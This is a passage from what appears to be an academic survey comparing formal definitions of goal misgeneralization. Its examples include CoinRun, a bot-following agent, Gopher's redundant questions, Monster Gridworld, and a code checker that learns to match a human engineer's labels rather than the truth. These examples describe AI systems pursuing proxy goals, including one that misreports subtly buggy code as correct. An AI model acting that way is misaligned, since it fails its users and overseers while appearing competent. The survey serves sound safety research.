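The obvious fix is to add a third condition, that the posterior favor some reward function other than $R$. One trajectory may not be enough to establish this. If an agent falls into a pit one square short of the coin, its path is also consistent with the goal of reaching the pit. We would need to pool many levels with the coin in different places, so that only "get the coin" explains the agent's behavior in all of them. We would also have to define when two reward functions represent different goals, since doubling every reward gives a new function but the same goal. Langosco later raised doubts about what type of object an agent's inner goal is.

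### How much the priors decide

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define. Orseau and colleagues had already accepted that the answer depends on the observer, and called their definition of agency "relative". Even a large amount of evidence does not always make the prior unimportant.

The most general option Orseau and colleagues discuss includes every computable device and weights each one by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its program in bits. But these programs include a planner with a goal plugged into it, so any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding a fixed number of bits. This limits how strong the evidence for agency can get, no matter how long we watch. They suggest also penalizing devices for the computing time they need. Everything might then look like an agent, because the agents' planning time isn't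 penalized, so they propose lowering the agents' prior to compensate. If we have to tune the priors until the classifications look right, we can't learn much from those classifications about where the boundary between agents and devices lies.

A restricted class of devices causes a different problem, which applies to "go right". Suppose a system crosses an open 20-by-20 grid from the left edge to the right edge in 19 steps. Orseau and colleagues' formulas give this trajectory a probability of 1 in 1,540 under a device that learns to keep going in the same direction, and 1 in 20 under the goal of reaching that particular end square. But that goal is one of 400, so it contributes only 1 in 8,000 to the agent mixture, and the other goals add little. The comparison therefore favors the device by about 5 to 1.

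A goal may well be the better explanation of behavior in CoinRun, where levels are full of obstacles. But Langosco and colleagues computed the two mixtures only for the gridworld, so they didn't show that CoinRun, the standard example of goal misgeneralization, satisfies their formal definition. They say the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. One version of the agent likelihood would require training a new system on every candidate reward function.

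An agent that changes its goal is also harder to classify. In one of Orseau and colleagues' trajectories, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned to another. With a single fixed goal, the agent mixture scored 92.1 against 64.5 for devices (lower is better), so the device explanation won. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional goal switches, the agent mixture's score improved to 30.3 and the agent explanation won. Langosco and colleagues left out this allowance, so their definition could classify a competent agent as a device if it changes its goal halfway through a level.

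*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a test that avoids weighing goals against devices as explanations. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything relevant.) The test checks whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with those of a rational agent that has beliefs and a goal. The system has to act optimally given its beliefs, so a trained network that makes occasional mistakes would fail the test.

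### Comparing with chance instead

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they compare a goal's predictions with random guessing instead of with devices. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, works as follows:

1. Choose a utility function $U$, which scores outcomes as a reward function does.
2. For each average score on $U$ that is possible in the environment, find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. These policies cover every level of competence.
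3. Take the one that best predicts what the system does, and measure how much better it predicts than a uniform guess.

In symbols, for a policy $\pi$ and the set $\Pi_U$ of policies from step 2,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right],$$

where $D$ runs over the system's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what it can take into account in making each one, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options.

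In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and it goes toward the side with cheese 80 percent of the time. The best available model predicts the cheese side with probability 0.8, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. Predicting each side with probability 0.5 gives −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward the cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

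If we already have a particular goal in mind, MEG needs no prior over goals and no list of devices. It gives a random policy a score of zero, so we no longer have to rule out a goal by a narrow comparison with a device that explains nothing.

MEG could also supply the comparison missing from Definition 2.1. We could score a CoinRun agent on the random-coin levels for two goals, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". A much higher score for the right-hand end would indicate a wrong goal, while the agent that dies on its way to the coin should still score well for "get the coin". MacDermott and colleagues didn't try this. We would also have to change their measure slightly, because a policy that reliably avoids the coin gets the same score for "get the coin" as one that reliably seeks it. They suggest making the score negative when a policy does worse than random.

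Without a candidate goal, their algorithm searches a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. They tested this in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares in which wind can push the agent onto a cliff. They widened the goal region from one square to four and measured the optimal policy each time. Its score on the true reward fell from 37.8 to between 17 and 21, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to do it. The score of the best utility function the search found stayed between 32 and 35.

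This happened because the optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so those appeared to be its only goals. The best explanation of a policy that serves the intended goal perfectly may be a different, narrower goal, so a definition of goal misgeneralization needs the low-reward condition as well as the condition that $R' \neq R$.

Intractability is still a problem, since MacDermott and colleagues expect that computing MEG may be infeasible in high-dimensional settings. Computing it also requires being able to run various policies in the environment. Even in CliffWorld, the search for utility functions was unreliable. With a one-square goal region, the utility functions it found scored 34.3 on average, less than the true reward's 37.8.

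Choosing what the utility function may depend on is another form of choosing a prior. If utility can depend on the system's own actions, and the class of functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. Hubinger's definitions had the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by letting utility depend on states of the world but not on actions, though the score can then be misleadingly low if we leave out the variable the system is optimizing.

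### Several agents, mixed goals and weak skills

Langosco and colleagues' remaining concern was that multi-agent systems don't fit naturally into a division between agents and devices, and these systems don't fit MEG much better. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add a second mouse to the cheese example. If the mice compete, each one's best move depends on the other's. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The causal diagram then contains a loop, which MEG doesn't allow, and the computation needed for the game-theoretic alternatives grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This matters less when the other party follows a fixed rule, like the bot that led Shah and colleagues' agent to the spheres in the wrong order, because we can treat that party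 as part of the environment.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that goals can be described at any level of detail. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just not to be hungry. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. I think they are right about the measures, but the objection is less damaging to a definition of goal misgeneralization, which only needs enough detail to distinguish the intended goal from its rival. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end are different enough for that.

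Sometimes a single goal doesn't explain all of an agent's behavior. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grids that contained a useless key. The model reached the goal square in 98.9 percent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 percent, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. "Reach the goal square" is clearly the best single explanation of this behavior, but it doesn't explain the moves toward the key.

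Arghal and colleagues also warn that a system may fail consistently because it lacks a skill rather than the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as those capabilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than random. An agent that tries hard for the coin but dies for lack of skill could score 1, while one that could get the coin but runs past it would score lower. The measure works only for tasks whose relevant capabilities we can identify and test separately.

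A good explanation should also predict behavior it was not based on. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colors and shapes in mazes. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, placing each pair in new mazes and recording which object the agent reached first. For each agent, they scored every object using three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct in 89.73 percent of cases.

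This is better evidence for a goal than a close fit to behavior already seen, and it makes the difference between $R$ and $R'$ a matter of degree, since an agent can value many objects to different extents. However, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on predicting an agent's behavior in new environments. Brown and Young also didn't compare their scores with a device, such as a simple reflex to move toward anything red. That reflex would also produce consistent choices between objects, and the scores would predict those choices just as well.

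## Can it be defined by what a model could do but does not do?

In 2022, Shah and colleagues proposed a definition meant to distinguish a wrong goal from a missing skill by what the model could do after a little more training.

### The definition

It rests on two terms, both of which apply to a particular setting, such as a set of test levels:

- A model is capable of a task if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with teaching the task from scratch. Tuning might mean changing a language model's prompt or briefly training a network on a few more examples.
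- A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if the model already does the corresponding task well, without any tuning.

The goals consistent with a model's behavior are therefore the capabilities it shows without help. Goal misgeneralization occurs when three conditions hold in the test setting:

1. The model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires.
2. Its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal.
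3. Its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

Langosco and colleagues' Definition 2.1 requires only goal-directed behavior and low reward, and it applies only to reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues' definition requires only some way to score performance, so it also covers a classifier or a language model that learns a task from examples in its prompt.

Condition 1 excludes models that couldn't pursue the intended goal. Suppose a delivery robot has legs that could climb stairs, but it has never learned to climb. In a new building, it leaves every parcel at the foot of the staircase. This could count as goal misgeneralization under Definition 2.1, because the robot earns little reward and reliably heads for the staircase. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure if teaching the robot to climb would take about as long as teaching an untrained robot.

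### Goals without anything inside

Under this definition, a model can have a goal without representing it internally or desiring anything. The idea comes from Dennett's intentional stance, an as-if view of beliefs and desires that Orseau and colleagues also built on. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts the view that having a particular belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about what is inside a person, with the view that it is more like having style or talent. A goal in Shah and colleagues' sense is closer to a talent, since we establish it from how well the model performs. Researchers can therefore apply the definition to networks that nobody knows how to interpret.

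But the definition requires less than the intentional stance does. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, explains that we adopt the stance because it gives correct predictions and no other stance would work so well. Langosco and colleagues kept a version of this requirement by comparing goals with devices. Shah and colleagues require only that the model do a task well, even if a simple reflex would predict its behavior equally well. Several goals can pass this test at once, and Shah and colleagues accept that behavior doesn't reveal a unique objective.

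### "What's 6?"

One of Shah and colleagues' examples uses Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind. The prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which the model evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3. Every expression had exactly two unknowns, so the model had to get their values from the user before answering. When it was then given expressions with one or three unknowns, it produced the right questions. When there were no unknowns, it produced redundant ones such as "What's 6?", even though the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known.

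Nobody changed the model's weights here. The "training" was the ten dialogues, and the test was a new expression.

The example fits the definition fairly well. Gopher could do harder versions of the task, and one more sample dialogue without unknowns would plausibly have been enough tuning, so condition 1 seems to hold. Condition 2 holds because the designers didn't want the model to ask pointless questions. For condition 3, the other goal would be to ask the user at least one question before answering. However, "continue in the format of the examples" also fits the behavior, and it sounds much less like a goal.

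### The anti-expert

The anti-expert is the bot described earlier that led an agent to colored spheres in the wrong order. Conditions 2 and 3 clearly hold, because the agent collected penalties and was good at following the bot.

Condition 1 is harder to assess. To visit the spheres in the right order while a bot is misleading it, the agent has to notice the penalties, stop following the bot, and work out the order for itself. It could observe its past rewards, so it had the necessary information, but it may not have learned to search for the order alone because it could often copy an expert in training. Under the definition, this is goal misgeneralization if a little practice with anti-experts would teach it to search alone, and a capability failure if it would have to learn from scratch how to infer an order from rewards, however competent it looks. Shah and colleagues rely on the skills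 the agent visibly keeps, which are mainly navigation and following.

### Monster Gridworld

In Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster attacks it. It can also pick up shields. When a monster attacks an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain, and only apples once the monsters are gone.

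Shah and colleagues trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. In 25 steps there were nearly always monsters left, so shields were always worth having. In the longer episodes the monsters eventually disappeared, but the agent kept collecting shields. It ended up with more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the agent trained on 200-step episodes.

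The agent still collected apples, so "collect shields" doesn't describe its goal. It seems to value both, with too much weight on shields, and there is a whole spectrum of such goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent collects 10 apples and 8 shields. A second strategy would have produced 15 apples and 3 shields, and a third 4 apples and 12 shields. If an apple is worth 1 and a shield is worth $w$, the agent's strategy beats the second when

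$$10+8w>15+3w,\quad\text{so } w>1,$$

and beats the third when

$$10+8w>4+12w,\quad\text{so } w<1.5.$$

Any value of $w$ between 1 and 1.5 makes the agent's behavior the best of the three. We can say that the agent overvalues shields, but not exactly what its goal is.

That may be enough for condition 3, which requires only some other goal. But we chose $w$ after seeing what the agent did. The more freely we can adjust the goal to fit the behavior, the less we can conclude from the agent doing well at it. This is a mild form of the problem that made Hubinger's definitions fail.

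### How quick is quickly, and how well is well?

Shah and colleagues call what counts as quick tuning "a thorny question". They took their notion of capability from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, a model that writes programs. That paper counts a model as capable of a task if it can be made to do the task by prompt engineering, by direct surgery on the network, or by tuning on much less data than the original training used. Success at another task that requires the first is also sufficient. These are only sufficient conditions, so they may miss some cases. Shah and colleagues turned the tuning condition into a definition, which implies that a model lacks any capability that quick tuning can't bring out.

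The Codex paper also restricts tuning to techniques that bring out latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities". This restriction is right but circular, because we wanted to use tuning to find out which capabilities the model already had.

Codex shows why the setting matters when judging what a model can do. When the prompt contained three example solutions with subtle bugs, the model wrote worse code than when the examples were correct, and the gap was wider for larger models. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* treats this as misalignment, because the model could write better code. But it also says that buggy prompts may have made the model perform worse because they were unfamiliar. In that case, Codex would be capable of writing good code after a clean prompt but not after a buggy one. The paper says this effect is probably small, since the training data contained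 plenty of poor code.

It also requires that a misaligned model be able to tell situations where the user wants one thing from situations where the user wants another. Shah and colleagues have no separate condition for this ability, but we could count it among the capabilities that the intended goal requires. Gopher would then have to be able to tell expressions with unknowns from those without.

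Comparing tuning with learning from scratch makes "quickly" only slightly more precise, because the comparison gives a ratio and someone still has to choose the cutoff. A model that knows Spanish will learn Portuguese faster than an untrained one, but we wouldn't normally say it could speak Portuguese all along.

Experiments on language models suggest that the cutoff also depends on what we mean by "well". *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured how much of the performance gap between an untuned model and a fully tuned one could be closed by training only a few parameters. Training between 10 and 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to 50 percent of the gap. Closing 95 percent took thousands or tens of thousands, perhaps a hundred times more. A smooth S-shaped curve fits the relationship, and no point on it marks where the model stops being capable.

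Quick tuning can also mislead us about what a model can do. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes capabilities that are only "weakly relevant" to a task, such as recognizing a spurious feature that predicts the right answers in the tuning data. A model can use such a capability to do well on that data without learning the wider task. If we tuned a CoinRun agent on levels where a new landmark always stood beside the coin, it might quickly learn to run to the landmark. We would then call the agent capable of getting coins when tuning had only replaced one proxy goal with another.

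### Trivial tasks

Condition 3 is supposed to exclude models that are merely incompetent, but taken literally it excludes almost none of them. A few lessons in the third room would probably teach either the runner or the staller to go left to the coin, so both meet condition 1. Neither gets the coin, so both meet condition 2. The runner does well at going right and the staller does well at standing still, so both meet condition 3. Unless we restrict what counts as a task, the definition classifies both as cases of goal misgeneralization.

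The agent that dies just before reaching the coin raises a similar problem. If it keeps dying this way, its behavior is consistent with the goal of getting close to the coin but not with the goal of getting it. Yet it seems wrong to say that the agent has a different goal.

Shah and colleagues add three desiderata, which they use to choose convincing examples:

1. **Misgeneralization.** The model behaves well in training and badly in the test setting.
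2. **Robust capabilities.** It has clear capabilities that it visibly retains in the test setting.
3. **Attributable goal.** There is some non-trivial task at which it achieves a near-optimal score in the test setting.

The desiderata fix part of the definition. "Near-optimal" is stricter than "well", but its meaning still depends on the scoring. "Non-trivial" rules out the staller, but only because we already agree that standing still is trivial. The second desideratum is weaker than condition 1, because a model can keep many capabilities and still lack one that the intended goal requires. For example, the agent that followed the anti-expert clearly meets the second desideratum but may not meet condition 1.

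One could measure triviality the same way as capability and call a task trivial if an untrained network does it well or learns to almost immediately. Standing still would be trivial, while running through a CoinRun level would not, because the agent has to get past obstacles. In the three rooms, "go right" would also be trivial, which seems acceptable because a world that simple leaves little room for skill. But the test would count exact random thrashing as a non-trivial task, a weakness it shares with William_S's proposal to measure capability by training time.

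*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a better restriction, which is to attribute a goal only when it unifies behaviors that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those behaviors, but the goal of getting food unifies them. A single mechanism presumably accounts for everything a thermostat does, so attributing a goal to it adds little.

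This requirement would exclude standing still and random thrashing. The agent that follows the bot would probably pass, because it has to steer around different obstacles while keeping up. "Ask at least one question" is a doubtful case, because "copy the format of the examples" covers the same behavior. However, we would again be comparing goals with mechanical explanations, as Langosco and colleagues do, and would need to decide which mechanical explanations to allow.

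### Has anyone found a better definition of capability?

Shah and colleagues hoped that later work would improve on their account of capability, but there is still no agreed replacement. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two conceptions. In the first, a model has a capability if it performs the right function over a specified set of inputs. In the second, it has the capability if some circuit inside it can perform that function, even if the circuit is never active. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires average performance above a baseline. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering brings it out, but absent if the model needs explicit training. A model that needs brief training on a few examples would lack the capability under this definition but have it under Shah and colleagues' account.

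Two proposals are more promising. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, say that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *Trying* means that the model's output is best explained as directed at the task. They suggest a behavioral test of whether the output changes when something relevant to the task changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant changes. If a model is really adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but rephrasing the question should not. The model only has to succeed under some suitable set of conditions, such as a particular style of prompt.

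This definition works well for goal misgeneralization because a model pursuing the wrong goal isn't trying to do the intended task, so failing at it doesn't show that the model is incapable of it. To show that Gopher could have answered directly, we would look for a prompt that gets it to try and reliably succeed.

Harding and Sharadin also explain why capability should not be defined by tuning. On their account, a tuned network is a new model, and tuning differs from ordinary training only in degree. Success after tuning that takes very little effort is indirect evidence that the original model had the capability, but it is not what it means to have the capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites their account and also distinguishes having a capability from successfully showing it.

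The account uses goals to define capabilities, while Shah and colleagues use capabilities to define goals, so the two definitions together are circular. We could avoid this by using the behavioral test for goals too. The agent's path should change if we change the anti-expert bot's route, but stay much the same if we change only the correct order of the spheres. These results would be good evidence that the agent is trying to follow the bot.

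But we would still need conditions under which it tries to find the right order. If there are none, the claim that it would succeed if it tried is very hard to assess. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a similar problem for a model whose training has removed every tendency to attempt a harmful task. They developed their test for language models and left agents trained by reinforcement learning to future work.

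The other proposal gives "quickly" a unit. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how many bits of useful information a model absorbs during tuning. For $n$ examples, the excess description length is

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\rm test}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer to example $i$, using the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. $L_{\rm test}(\theta^*)$ is the average number of bits needed for a new example, using the final model's predictions. Suppose each answer initially takes 3 more bits to encode than it will at the end of training. If training on one example removes the whole excess, the EDL is 3 bits. If the excess falls steadily to zero over 1,000 examples, the EDL is about 1,500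 bits.

Bringing out an existing capability should therefore take far fewer bits than teaching a new one. *Bits That Count* reports differences of several orders of magnitude, and finds that a single example can sometimes unlock much of a model's maximum performance. As the dataset grows, the EDL per example falls steadily when the model already has the capability, but may rise at first when the model has to learn it. Teaching a model a relevant skill beforehand, such as multiplication, reduced the information it needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

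The shape of the curve is especially useful for Shah and colleagues' purposes because it doesn't require an arbitrary limit on the number of examples. Donoway and colleagues also explain that when a model has several skills and is uncertain only about which one to use, a single example can be enough to show it. A model with a misgeneralized goal is in much the same position, since it has the skills for the intended task and needs to learn only which task to do.

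Where it applies, the measure is a clear improvement on "quickly". But it depends on the training algorithm, and an early fall in EDL per example can be misleading, because the model may only be learning the format of the answers. This would complicate the Gopher case, where format is most of what the model has to learn. Donoway and colleagues also restrict their analysis to supervised tuning, in which the model sees correct answers, so it doesn't yet apply directly to the gridworld agent or the agent with the spheres.

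Friedl and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without asking whether the agent had a latent capability to pursue the intended goal in the new situations. Their definition covers an agent that was optimal for the training objective but acts optimally for some other utility function in the new situations, while doing very badly by the original one. The robot that never learned to climb stairs could therefore count as a case of goal misgeneralization again, provided that it takes parcels to the staircase optimally.

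## Can it be defined by which policies are optimal?

Friedl and colleagues' definition compares an agent's behavior with the best behavior for each of two utility functions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a similar idea a year earlier to prove when ordinary training can go wrong.

### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues divide the world into levels. A level fixes whatever can vary between episodes, such as the walls of a maze and where the cheese is, and the policy can see which level it is in. They write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, which is the total reward it can expect there under reward function $R$, with later rewards counting for less. Returns lie between 0 and 1. If $R$ is the intended goal and $\tilde R$ is the proxy goal, then:

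- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for $\tilde R$ is also optimal for $R$.
- A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for $\tilde R$ falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on $R$.

In one test environment, a mouse is supposed to reach the cheese in a maze but could instead learn to go to the top left corner.

| Maze | Type of level | Reason |
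|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Non-distinguishing | The shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese |
| Cheese elsewhere, both reachable | Distinguishing | The mouse can go to the corner and stay there |
| Cheese elsewhere, corner walled off | Distinguishing | Every policy is equally good at reaching the corner, including those that ignore the cheese |
| Cheese walled off | Non-distinguishing | Every policy is equally good at reaching the cheese |

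If following the proxy costs something in a level, but never more than $C$, the level belongs to neither type.

In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger fraction $\beta$ of the deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The shift is worrying when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1, because training then almost never penalizes the proxy and deployment almost always does.

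### When ordinary training permits the failure

Ordinary training tries to maximize the average return over the training levels. It rarely finds the exact maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum as a possible result. By their Theorem 1, if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one of these policies is exactly optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and also satisfies

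$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda^{\rm Deploy})<\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda^{\rm Deploy})-\beta C,$$

where $\Lambda^{\rm Deploy}$ is the distribution of deployment levels.

The proof builds such a policy one level at a time, which works because the policy can see which level it is in:

1. In each distinguishing level, choose a policy that is optimal for the proxy but falls more than $C$ short on the intended goal. The definition guarantees that there is one.
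2. In every other level, choose any policy that is optimal for the proxy.
3. In training, the non-distinguishing levels cost nothing. The distinguishing levels make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the total and cost at most 1 each, so the average loss is at most $\alpha$, which is no more than $\varepsilon$.
4. In deployment, the distinguishing levels make up a fraction $\beta$ and cost more than $C$ each, so the average loss is more than $\beta C$.

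For example, let $\alpha=0.02$, $\beta=1$, $C=0.8$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$. Suppose the best possible return is 1 in every level, and a policy that follows the proxy gets 1 in non-distinguishing levels but only 0.1 in distinguishing ones. Its average return in training is

$$0.98\times 1+0.02\times 0.1=0.982,$$

which is only 0.018 below the maximum, so training could stop there. In deployment, its return is 0.1, which is 0.9 below the maximum and worse than the theorem's bound of 0.8.

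Training to within 0.01 of the maximum would rule out this policy but might not solve the problem. A policy could learn the right behavior in the few distinguishing levels it saw in training and still follow the proxy in all the others. Such a policy can be perfect in training and fail completely if deployment uses different levels.

A real network would probably not behave like this, because it tends to apply what it learns in one level to similar ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out these inductive biases, so Theorem 1 shows only that the failure is possible. It is therefore compatible with Langosco and colleagues' finding that placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels was enough to largely prevent the failure.

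### Minimax regret

A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the policy's own return. Minimax regret training seeks the policy with the lowest worst-case regret by having an adversary choose the levels where the agent's regret is highest. By Theorem 2, any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on the intended goal in deployment.

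A policy that can see which level it is in could be optimal in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels, including the deployment mixture. The policy that earned 0.982 in training would have a regret of 0.9 in the distinguishing levels, so the adversary would keep choosing those levels until the policy improved.

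The converse also holds, since any policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on every mixture has worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$. If the policy can't see everything relevant about the level, the guarantee is weaker, because there may be no policy that is optimal in every level. The adversary also needs access to levels that distinguish the goals, and the reward has to be correct in those levels.

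Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three gridworlds. With ordinary training, agents needed about 10 percent of levels to be distinguishing to generalize correctly in two of the environments, and about 1 percent in the third. Agents trained with the best regret-based method, which computed each level's maximum return exactly, generalized well at every nonzero fraction tested, down to 0.001 percent. When the same method estimated the maximum return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in one environment, where the agent had to collect keys and open chests.

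The theorem and the experiments use different standards of success. Theorem 2 guarantees a high return on the intended goal without reference to the proxy, so it rules out incompetence as well as a wrong goal. To show goal misgeneralization in the experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for a low return, but also checked that the agents did well in non-distinguishing levels and earned a high proxy return in distinguishing ones.

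### Is this a definition of the failure?

Goal misgeneralization "can arise" under a proxy-distinguishing shift, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues put it, but the shift is not itself the failure. An agent that learned to find coins, despite never seeing one out of place in training, would do well under the same shift.

However, we can turn Theorem 1's description of a failed policy into a definition. A policy misgeneralizes, relative to $R$ and $\tilde R$, if it is nearly optimal for $R$ in training, optimal for $\tilde R$ in deployment, and far from optimal for $R$ in deployment. With "go right" as the proxy, this definition counts the runner from the three rooms as goal misgeneralization, but not the staller. We choose the proxy before looking at the behavior, so we can't invent a goal of standing still in room 3 to fit the staller.

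The definition still includes some incompetent agents. In a maze where the corner is walled off, every policy is optimal for reaching the corner. A mouse that wanders at random and never finds the cheese would therefore count as pursuing the corner. The word "some" in the definition of a distinguishing level causes this problem. We could fix it by requiring every policy that is optimal for the proxy to do badly on the intended goal.

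Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't always distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure. In an appendix, they consider training that maximizes the agent's return in the worst levels an adversary can find. The adversary can choose impossible levels, where every policy earns nothing, so the agent has no reason to learn anything. They call the resulting theorem a proof of susceptibility to goal misgeneralization, but it establishes only a low return. When they tried this kind of training, the agents weren't capable in any levels, which is a capability failure by their own description.

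Naming a proxy can also be difficult. In the environment with keys and chests, the agent seemed to value keys too highly, but no single reward function obviously described its goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead measured how many keys it carried. The test levels contained only three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggested it was collecting too many.

### Friedl and colleagues' definition

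Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how variables affect one another. Some variables describe the world, some are the agent's decisions, and one is the utility, or score. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

A distribution shift is an intervention on the diagram. An intervention replaces the mechanism that normally sets a variable and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). For example, an intervention could make a wind gauge always show zero without changing the wind.

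An agent is then a map $\Gamma$ that assigns a policy $\Gamma(\sigma)$ to each possible shift $\sigma$. It is robustly capable on a set of distributions, with respect to some utility, if its policy is optimal for that utility on every one of them. Three definitions build on this, where $U$ is the training objective and $\tilde U$ is another utility function:

- **Goal-environment ambiguity:** $U$ and $\tilde U$ have exactly the same optimal policies on every training distribution.
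- **Substantial divergence:** on at least one distribution, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ is very suboptimal for $U$.
- **Goal misgeneralization (Definition 9):** the agent is robustly capable with respect to $U$ on the training distributions. On the new distributions, it is robustly capable with respect to some other $\tilde U$, but its policies are very suboptimal for $U$.

Ambiguity and divergence describe a situation in which the failure can happen. Definition 9 describes the failure itself.

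By Lemma 1, training may produce an agent that misgeneralizes if it could produce any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions, and if the environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ everywhere. This agent is also optimal for $U$ in training because of the ambiguity, so training could produce it. But it does very badly by $U$ on some new distribution, because $\tilde U$ diverges substantially from $U$.

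Like Theorem 1, this lemma is about what is possible. It assumes that training doesn't favor some agents over others that do equally well, or at least not in any way the developers know of. If they knew that their network would learn the intended goal first, the lemma wouldn't apply.

### Checking code

In Friedl and colleagues' example, an agent learns to predict whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. All the training labels are right, so during training, predicting the engineer's label works as well as predicting whether the code is correct. The two policies differ on adversarial code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

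Suppose the agent then has to check 100 programs, each with a bug the engineer would miss. An agent that predicts the engineer's label calls all of them correct. It scores 100 out of 100 for matching the engineer and 0 for matching the truth, so it meets Definition 9 if $U$ rewards the truth.

If only 5 of the 100 programs had such a bug, the agent would score 95 for matching the truth. Definition 9 gives no threshold for "very suboptimal", so it's unclear whether this score qualifies. We at least have to choose a number for Abdel Sadek and colleagues' $C$.

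Whether an agent counts as misgeneralizing also depends on what the training objective would reward in situations outside training. The labels came from the engineer, so we could equally take $U$ to reward matching the engineer's label. The agent that predicts the label would then still be optimal for $U$ on the adversarial code, and the agent that tells the truth would be the one that misgeneralizes. Friedl and colleagues avoid this in their proof about honesty by taking $U$ to reward the most likely truth. That choice is sensible, but it relies on what the developers intended, since the two versions of $U$ gave identical scores throughout training.

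### What the demand for optimality excludes

Definition 9 requires the agent to be exactly optimal in training. The policy that earned 0.982 out of 1 wouldn't qualify, although it is the kind of policy Theorem 1 is about. The CoinRun agents wouldn't qualify either if they ever died on a training level they could have completed. Taken literally, the definition probably excludes every published example that involves a trained network.

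The definition based on Theorem 1 is less strict, because it allows a loss of $\varepsilon$ in training. But it still requires the policy to be exactly optimal for the proxy in deployment, so a mouse that took one unnecessary step on its way to the corner would not meet the definition.

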